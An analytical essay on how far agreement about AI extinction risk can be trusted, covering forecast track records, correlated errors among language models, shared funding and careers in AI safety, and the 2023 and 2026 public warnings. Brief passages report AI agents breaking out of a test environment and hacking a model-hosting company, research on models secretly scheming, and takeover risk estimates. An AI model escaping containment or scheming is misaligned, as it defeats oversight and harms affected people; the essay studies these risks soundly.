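### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made about the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest, the website that ran the survey. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes like human extinction. If people who fear AI tend to exaggerate its progress, this group's predictions should have been too high.

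| Measure | Value when survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
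| Americans who name advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters guessed too low on five of the seven measures, though only slightly on two of those. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Their largest overestimate, in relative terms, was of public concern. Forecasters who were worried themselves may have assumed that others would soon share their concern.

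Part of the error in the revenue forecasts had a common cause. The survey gave all forecasters a current revenue of $4.7 billion for the three companies combined, but this total used an OpenAI figure from several months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. With the same expected growth from that starting point, the median forecast would have been about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold, much faster than forecasters expected.

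People who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later. The organisers have since opened a 2026 survey, which they can't fully score until the year ends.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

An estimate of AI risk depends on whether very powerful AI will arrive and on whether it will cause a catastrophe if it does. The scored forecasts mainly bear on its arrival. Suppose a superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, based on a 40% chance that powerful AI would arrive by then and a 1% chance that it would cause extinction if it did. The results since 2022 might persuade her to raise the 40% to 90%, which would raise her overall estimate to 0.9%. She couldn't go above 1% without also changing her mind about how dangerous such AI would be. Changing their views on arrival alone could close the eightfold gap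 between the two groups in the tournament only if superforecasters had started with less than a one-in-eight chance that powerful AI would arrive.

Faster progress might also make AI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare, but benchmark scores don't measure whether it does. Someone could accept every result above and still think people will keep control of AI.

The errors that experts and superforecasters share are more informative about how far to trust agreement between them. The two groups have different backgrounds, yet AI surprised both in the same direction. Their median forecasts also both put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% or less, and this agreement could reflect a shared error too.

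Forecasts of extinction will never have a useful record of their own, because nobody could score them after an extinction and survival would barely distinguish between them. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity survives until 2100 was 99.62%, and the experts' was 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, that the lack of scored forecasts is a problem for predictions of advanced AI generally. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about timelines and risk. But people who disagree can still share an error, since estimates of 20%, 40% and 60% might all be too high.

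Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from the fact that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent, which seems too strong, because the people behind all of them have watched the same AI systems improve.

### Language models

Researchers can measure error correlation much more precisely in language models, because they can put the same thousands of questions to each one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting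 than others and people would often choose the same ones too. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often, which tempting answers alone wouldn't explain.

Developers often use several models as a panel of judges, for example to decide which of two answers is better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%.

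The models all agreed on 32% of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges who were each right about 68% of the time would all agree on only about 3%. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit" if it remains after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, and treat it as evidence of dependence. Easy questions don't seem to be the main explanation here. Kohli found that how much people disagreed about each pair accounted for at most about a third of the panel's lost accuracy on any of three sets of questions. When the nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

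Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. This comparison favors people because the majority's answer was defined as the right one, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the most accurate models shared more of their errors:

| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
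|---|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors were more strongly correlated than those of two copies of one small model that differed only in their random training seed (0.36 to 0.39). Kim and colleagues had also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and design.

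A faulty answer key could produce some of this correlation. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, and each model independently makes genuine mistakes on another 4% of questions, each will appear to be right about 92% of the time. The apparent errors of any two models will have a correlation of 0.46, because both lose marks whenever the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the answers hardly changed the correlation among the small models. But those models made many more mistakes of their own, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation for the leading models.

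Adding small models to the leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the added independence did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy. A majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies.

Forecasts are harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. He subtracted 1 from each probability if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. He concludes that they are effectively a single oracle. Yet if half of all events happen, two people who write down random probabilities between 0 and 1 will have errors with a correlation of

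$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.083} = 0.75$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.083 the variance of the guesses. Their errors go together because the same outcome enters both. The figure of 0.77 is thus weak evidence that the models think alike. It is more telling that all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Experts who consult the same models

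Experts who consult the same few language models gain a new shared source of error. Suppose that twenty experts make errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, close to the figure for the larger Delft panels. The variance of their average is 0.43. Each expert then moves halfway towards the estimate of one language model, whose error also has a variance of 1. If the model's error is uncorrelated with theirs, each expert's variance falls to 0.5 and the variance of their average falls to 0.36. If the model's error has a correlation of 0.4 with each expert's, the experts still become more accurate individually, with a variance of 0.7, but their average becomes less accurate, with a variance of 0.56.

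There is a little evidence that models share people's errors. Spiro's models overestimated probabilities on largely the same kinds of question as Metaculus forecasters had before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87). He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But he compared only five categories of question, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

An experiment in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) comes closer to testing the effect on a group. In late 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as a stock index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and others had the same model with instructions to reason badly. A control group had a weaker assistant that gave no forecasts. Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced individual errors, by 24%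 and 28%. The effect on the group's median forecast was unclear and depended on one question about Bitcoin, which many participants seem to have misunderstood. Without that question, the errors were:

| Assistant | Average individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good instructions | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, bad instructions | 0.47 | 0.28 |

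With the badly instructed assistant, individuals became more accurate but the error of the group's median almost doubled, as we would expect if people had adopted the same errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers dropped the Bitcoin question after seeing the results, leaving just five questions.

Spiro looked for the same effect among real forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He checked whether forecasts then moved towards the models' answers by more than the eventual outcomes would explain. The forecasters moved about 0.2 points for every 10 points between them and the models, which was not distinguishable from zero. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when ChatGPT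 had been available for only two months. Forecasters could not have consulted the models whose answers Spiro used, because those models did not exist yet. His result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters who have now used such models for years.

People seem willing to follow several models that agree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted outcomes such as income and criminal reoffending with advice from up to five AI systems. When all five agreed, they were usually right, and participants did well by following them. The same habit would presumably mislead people when the systems all agreed on a wrong answer.

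None of these studies measured whether experts' estimates of AI risk have become more alike because the experts use the same models. Shared use could have this effect. For example, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did most of the drafting of Sarma and colleagues' review of AI forecasting, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues disclose this, so readers can allow for it. If other researchers use the same models without disclosing it, two reports on AI risk could agree partly because the same models helped write both.

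## Training, funding and sources shared by labs, funders and institutes

Language models are the newest influence shared by people who study AI risk. Many of these people also have former employers, funders, teachers and data in common, and much of this is on the public record. People with these ties can be wrong together if the ties give them the same evidence, methods or incentives, or if their employers preferred people who already agreed.

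### Careers

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where METR began as a project, and later joined the US government's institute for testing AI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He still advises the government centre but will recuse himself there from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, and that METR has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving.

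Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to *Why I joined AISI*, before he moved to the UK's AI Security Institute. He was chief scientist there and now has the same job at Resolution, a new research organisation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Someone who counted organisations instead of people could count Irving's opinion four times.

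Recusal removes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't change how someone reasons or what his former colleagues learned from him. But people who change jobs also take useful knowledge with them. UK AISI's technical staff of over 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who probably know better than most outsiders what to look for in a company's model. Researchers could test whether shared careers produce shared errors by scoring old forecasts about AI and checking whether former colleagues erred in the same direction more often than equally expert people who had never worked together.

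Colleagues can also disagree sharply. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by people then at the UK institute, criticises research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue their own goals. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and saw human traits that weren't there. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. The two positions are compatible, because the critics were judging evidence about current systems and Irving was estimating the danger from future ones. But the critics challenged evidence that other worried researchers rely on, which they would not have done if they were merely repeating their colleagues' views.

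### Grants

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders of AI safety, with amounts that are often estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
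| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total was about 72% in 2025 and should be about 54% in 2026. These shares are approximate because some money appears in two rows and the 2025 figure includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the 2025 figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million.

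One measure of this concentration is the number of equal funders that would produce it, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. These figures overstate the variety of funding sources because the funders share donors. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026.

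Grants affect which experiments people run and who can afford to stay in the field, even though they don't change an experiment's result. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If those two people favour applicants who take AI risk seriously, dozens of organisations may agree partly because the same few people chose them. If a funder supported only researchers who put the risk above 5%, its grantees would all agree that it was above 5% whether or not that was true, so their agreement on that point would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Their agreement on other questions, or a change of mind after the grant, could still be informative.

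Coefficient Giving explains its urgency partly by pointing out that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, though it also cites rapid progress, AI companies' revenue and its own staff's use of AI. Some of those experts presumably work for organisations it funds, so there is a risk of circularity. Anyone who treats the surge in grants as further evidence that transformative AI is close would be counting the experts' opinions twice.

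Funders could test whether grants change opinions by following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed one. If the winners became much more worried about AI than the others, the money or the work it paid for would be the likely cause. If the two groups' views stayed alike, and both were more worried than other researchers from the start, selection would be a better explanation for grantees' concern. At least some grantees feel free to criticise the field. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, described AI safety researchers as living in an intellectual bubble.

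### Fellowships

Many newcomers enter the field through MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced researchers for about three months. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute, METR and others. About 80% of former fellows now work directly on AI safety or security. One of them co-founded Apollo Research, whose staff now mentor new fellows. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, roughly 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and the closely related Good Ventures Foundation.

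MATS fellows may pick up the same methods from their mentors, and they may also have been alike before they arrived. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years and that the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants close to the cut-off, MATS could compare those who just got in with those who just missed, as a funder could with its own applicants. Asking fellows who left AI safety why they left would also help, since a survey of the field could easily miss people who stopped believing in the danger.

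A shared method can lead people to underestimate a danger as well as to exaggerate it. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from the workings of its neural network, has attracted many trainees. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, offer a lighter explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If several companies checked their models with this method and it missed the same kind of deception each time, they would all be too confident that their models were safe.

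### Who writes with whom

*A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations, but how much contact they have with people who think differently matters more than how many there are. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* studies how the field developed and describes a community that spread its ideas through careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prizes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises that study as evidence of close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture.

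AI safety research is largely separate from AI ethics research, which deals mostly with present harms such as biased decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. The links between the fields were also fragile, because 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of those links.

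The fields may be less separate than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller report percentages for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) that yield exactly the overall 83.1% if every author belongs to one field or the other. They therefore seem to have left out authors who used both vocabularies or assigned each to one field, although these authors are the most likely to connect the two.

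Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers and labelled 95.4% of them "disengagement". They describe this as a refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score on their scale. A paper about a narrow technical problem could easily get that score even if its authors weren't refusing to deal with those tensions.

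Neither study measured errors. Separation could let mistakes go uncorrected in each field, but it also makes agreement between the fields stronger evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance of AI, and groups that rarely work together are less likely to have copied these concerns from each other. There is less to compare on extinction because ethics researchers mostly study other harms.

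### One graph behind many forecasts

People who have never met can still rely on the same measurement. METR publishes a widely used series of "time horizons" for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. This kind of measure came up in four of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues as a way to track progress towards automated AI research. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, observed that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and took this to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence.

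Forecasting models overlap too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a forecast by one of its researchers that uses a simplified version of another group's AI Futures Model. If the two models gave similar dates, this would mostly show that the simplified version approximates the original well.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its results depend on a very small, biased sample of its researchers' peers. These flaws would affect a forecast differently. Suppose a model can do two-hour tasks, this time horizon doubles every four months, and forecasters want to know when the model will manage a 2,000-hour task, about a year of work. That takes ten doublings, or 40 months. If METR's sample of people were slow and all the task times were double what they should be, the true horizon would be one hour. The model would need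 one more doubling, so everybody's forecast would be four months too early.

Unrealistic tasks could cause a much larger forecasting error. If the horizon for ordinary, messy work doubled only every eight months, ten doublings would take 80 months, and everyone who relied on the graph would have predicted them more than three years too early. METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve collaboration. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR staff member, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people read too much into the graph in many ways.

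A second measurement helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* used four measures of AI capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. But Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI has a $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving, but for this question the shared focus on programming and mathematics seems a more likely source of common error than the shared funder. A study of AI progress on long collaborative projects would be a better check than another set of programming tests.

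### What the companies can see

Staff at AI companies may have evidence that nobody else has, such as unannounced accidents, the results of internal tests and the behaviour of unreleased models. This is probably the largest body of separate information in the field, because each company sees mainly its own systems. But Transformer reports that some company researchers have little more access than academics do.

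The gap could grow if companies or governments increasingly keep AI systems with advanced research abilities to themselves. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected this. Their more detailed results are less decisive. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release such systems, half expected them to stay internal and a fifth expected a public release.

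Government institutes have some of the same information as the companies. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked voluntarily with the British and American institutes in 2025 and gave them deep access to their systems. An institute that runs its own tests adds evidence because it can catch the company's mistakes, but it can't correct for anything the company chose not to show it, so the two could still share an error.

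The public sees even less, and companies influence what it sees. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they might not be able to publish. Suppose companies run twenty tests for dangerous behaviour, get ten alarming results and ten reassuring ones, and publish all the reassuring results but only five of the alarming ones. Outsiders may then conclude that the danger is smaller than insiders think, even if both groups reason equally well.

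Outsiders could test whether insiders know more by asking insiders to record predictions about unreleased systems, then scoring those predictions once the facts are public. If insiders did no better than well-informed outsiders, their confidence would deserve little extra weight. A good score would support their claims about what AI can do, but not necessarily their estimates of extinction risk.

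### Who gains from a warning

A warning tends to be stronger evidence when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Suppose that a company's executives would warn of catastrophe 60% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't, because warnings make their products sound powerful. Their warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. An employee who would lose her job and her shares might speak out 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it weren't, which gives a ratio of 10. The risk of loss strengthens the evidence only if it deters false warnings proportionally more than true ones. If it cut both of the executives' percentages by two thirds, to 20% and 10%, the ratio would still be 2.

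Giving something up to issue a warning is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. If the same mistaken argument convinces ten employees to resign, their sacrifices are real, but they all share one error. The public warnings of September 2026 therefore raise two separate questions: what the speakers gave up and how they reached their views.

Transformer argues that warnings by AI companies are often not against their interests. Tobacco companies denied that cigarettes were dangerous, but AI companies say that their technology could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people to build it. This self-interest is a good reason to discount their general statements about how powerful AI will be, but it explains specific bad news less well. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar inside the company than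 claims about its downsides, which suggests that detailed admissions do go against a company's interests. A company's announcement that its safeguards had failed should therefore usually count for more than a prediction that AI might end the world.

Funders, institutes and safety non-profits have budgets that depend on AI risk being a problem, so they would be speaking against their interest if they said that the risk is small or that a large grant achieved nothing. Irving wants a pause in AI development, which would hurt the AI companies but probably not Resolution, since it plans no large training runs. His warning could still be correct, and his years inside two AI companies are a reason to listen to it, but it gets no extra weight as a statement against interest.

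Some funding creates the opposite incentive, because researchers who hope for grants linked to AI companies might hesitate to embarrass those companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and is about to become one of the biggest funders of AI safety. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of a £27 million research programme run by UK AISI. Some funders have tried to avoid this problem. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and that Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. Opposing incentives can be useful to a reader, because a finding that both a company and its critics accept is harder to attribute to either side's interests.

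Sceptics in universities and companies also have shared interests and training. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed research on AI alignment as "very fringe", according to the AI professor David Krueger, and Saphra compared this attitude to suspicion of a religious recruiter. A young computer scientist could absorb it from her teachers without examining the arguments, just as a MATS fellow could absorb the opposite attitude. The incentives have since changed. Fifteen years ago, academics endangered their reputations by taking AI risk seriously, but AI safety now attracts students and large grants, so those who reject the risk may be giving up funding.

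## Public warnings: the 2023 extinction statement and September 2026

Many people who work on AI warned the public about extinction at nearly the same time in May 2023, and again in September 2026. Newspapers reported both sets of warnings as agreement among experts. The opinions behind the warnings could have formed over years, even though the warnings reached the public within a few days.

### Twenty-two words

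On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research, had not signed. None of Meta's leaders had either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They may each have thought the risk small, or all have followed one company position.

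Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the sentence was short so that people could sign it even if they disagreed about the nature of the risks or the remedies. He said a list of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, another non-profit had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Its letter attracted more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI companies.

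The short sentence drew those signatures without committing anyone to a probability of extinction. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sign it sincerely, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI could cause human extinction. He wrote two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he had read the statement as a comparison and agreed that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Schneier also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. His case shows that counting signatures can overstate agreement, though not how common such misreadings were.

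The order of signing matters too. The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the companies, where some employees signed. An engineer who saw Hinton's name might have signed because she trusted him. Hendrycks explained the signatures differently, calling the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

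The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that severe risks can be hard to talk about, and that its one-sentence warning was partly meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. This knowledge makes it safer to speak about a danger, whether or not the danger is real.

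### When speaking is contagious

Suppose ten engineers at one company have each believed for a year that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. One is willing to say so publicly even if nobody else has. Another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first engineer speaks, the other nine follow within days, although nobody has changed their mind. If the engineer who was waiting for one colleague had been waiting for two, only the first would have spoken. Outsiders would then have heard one warning instead of ten, even though the engineers' beliefs were the same.

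This is a cascade in willingness to speak. Each new speaker reveals an opinion she already held, whereas the farmers' later choices in the information cascade concealed their private evidence. A reader who knew nothing about the company's staff would learn something from each of the ten, but would still have to ask whether they had formed their opinions separately.

The reader would also hear mostly from one side, because an engineer at the same company who thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to say so the week her colleagues are warning of extinction.

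### September and October 2026

The autumn's warnings followed a summer of incidents and protests. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

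Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. He had researched AI model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gives Hubinger's estimate and reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, confirmed some of Coxon's claims. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

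| Date | Speaker | Present and past employers | Stated chance | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic until that day, earlier OpenAI | No figure; AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade |
| 8 September | Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Over 10% that AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation (board); earlier OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, US government | 4% and 15% for irreversible loss of control | One year and three years |
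| 9 September | Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto (emeritus), earlier Google | 10% for extinction is "not unreasonable" | Perhaps ten years or less |
| 29 September | Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% for extinction | None given |
| 3 October | Geoffrey Irving | Resolution; earlier OpenAI, DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute | About 50% that everyone dies | None given, but the next two to ten years decide |

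Christiano gave his figures in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) and warned that they were not based on a precise model. Nanda's estimate comes from a set of video testimonials, which The Jerusalem Post described in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the videos to help worried researchers reach the public, so one would expect the people in them to be worried.

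Four of the six speakers mentioned a number close to 10% at some point that autumn, but they may agree less than this suggests, because 10% is a convenient round number. Someone choosing between 1%, 10% and 50% might say 10% for anything from about 3% to 22%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes a similar point, that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures also cover time spans too different for them to confirm one another. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reports that Hubinger also called the risk from current models low, so his 10% depends on what companies build later.

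News reports could also make estimates seem more numerous than they were. A Chinese account of Hinton's BBC interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon, so anyone who also read an accurate report might count one estimate as two.

### What was new

In 2025, Hinton put the chance that AI would take over at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. His estimate of 10% in September 2026 was at the bottom of that range, so Coxon had not led him to raise it. His time span had shortened, though. He told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

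Others had given similar figures before. Axios notes that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he didn't think the problem was "completely doomed", but that remark is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk.

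An estimate made before September can't have been caused by that month's events, but earlier influences may have shaped it. Chivers mentions that Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016. Coxon, Christiano and Irving all worked at OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors had also funded efforts for about a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and these efforts produced a stream of recruits for AI companies, universities and the federal government. The warnings of 2026 could therefore all depend partly on arguments that a small group developed ten years earlier.

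Hubinger told outsiders something more specific than a probability when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned. If true, this might be because senior people see more evidence, or because the people who joined these companies early were already the most worried.

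Christiano's later change of mind is also informative. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying in November that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Two months earlier he had said 4%. This change takes the odds from 1:24 to 1:9, which corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. He cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He may also have learned things on OpenAI's board that outsiders can't see, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

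The true change could be smaller, since he was distinguishing 10% from 1%, not from 4%. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a figure of 20% from a lecture he gave that month. Comparing the 4% with that figure would be a worse mistake, because the 20% also covered collateral damage from misaligned AI that would stop people going about their normal lives.

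Christiano called his September figures "all-things-considered" estimates, which suggests that they already take his colleagues' views into account. If they do, a reader who also counts those colleagues' views will count some of the same evidence twice.

### Why so many spoke at once

A cascade in belief is the least likely explanation for the researchers' statements. Hubinger, Marks and Benton backed Coxon within about two days, and all three already worked on AI safety, so one resignation is unlikely to have persuaded them that AI might kill everyone. They described what they and their colleagues already thought.

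Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024, and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026. He suggests that anger about data centres had made the public receptive, and that an "availability cascade" may have followed, which is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. Such a cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike.

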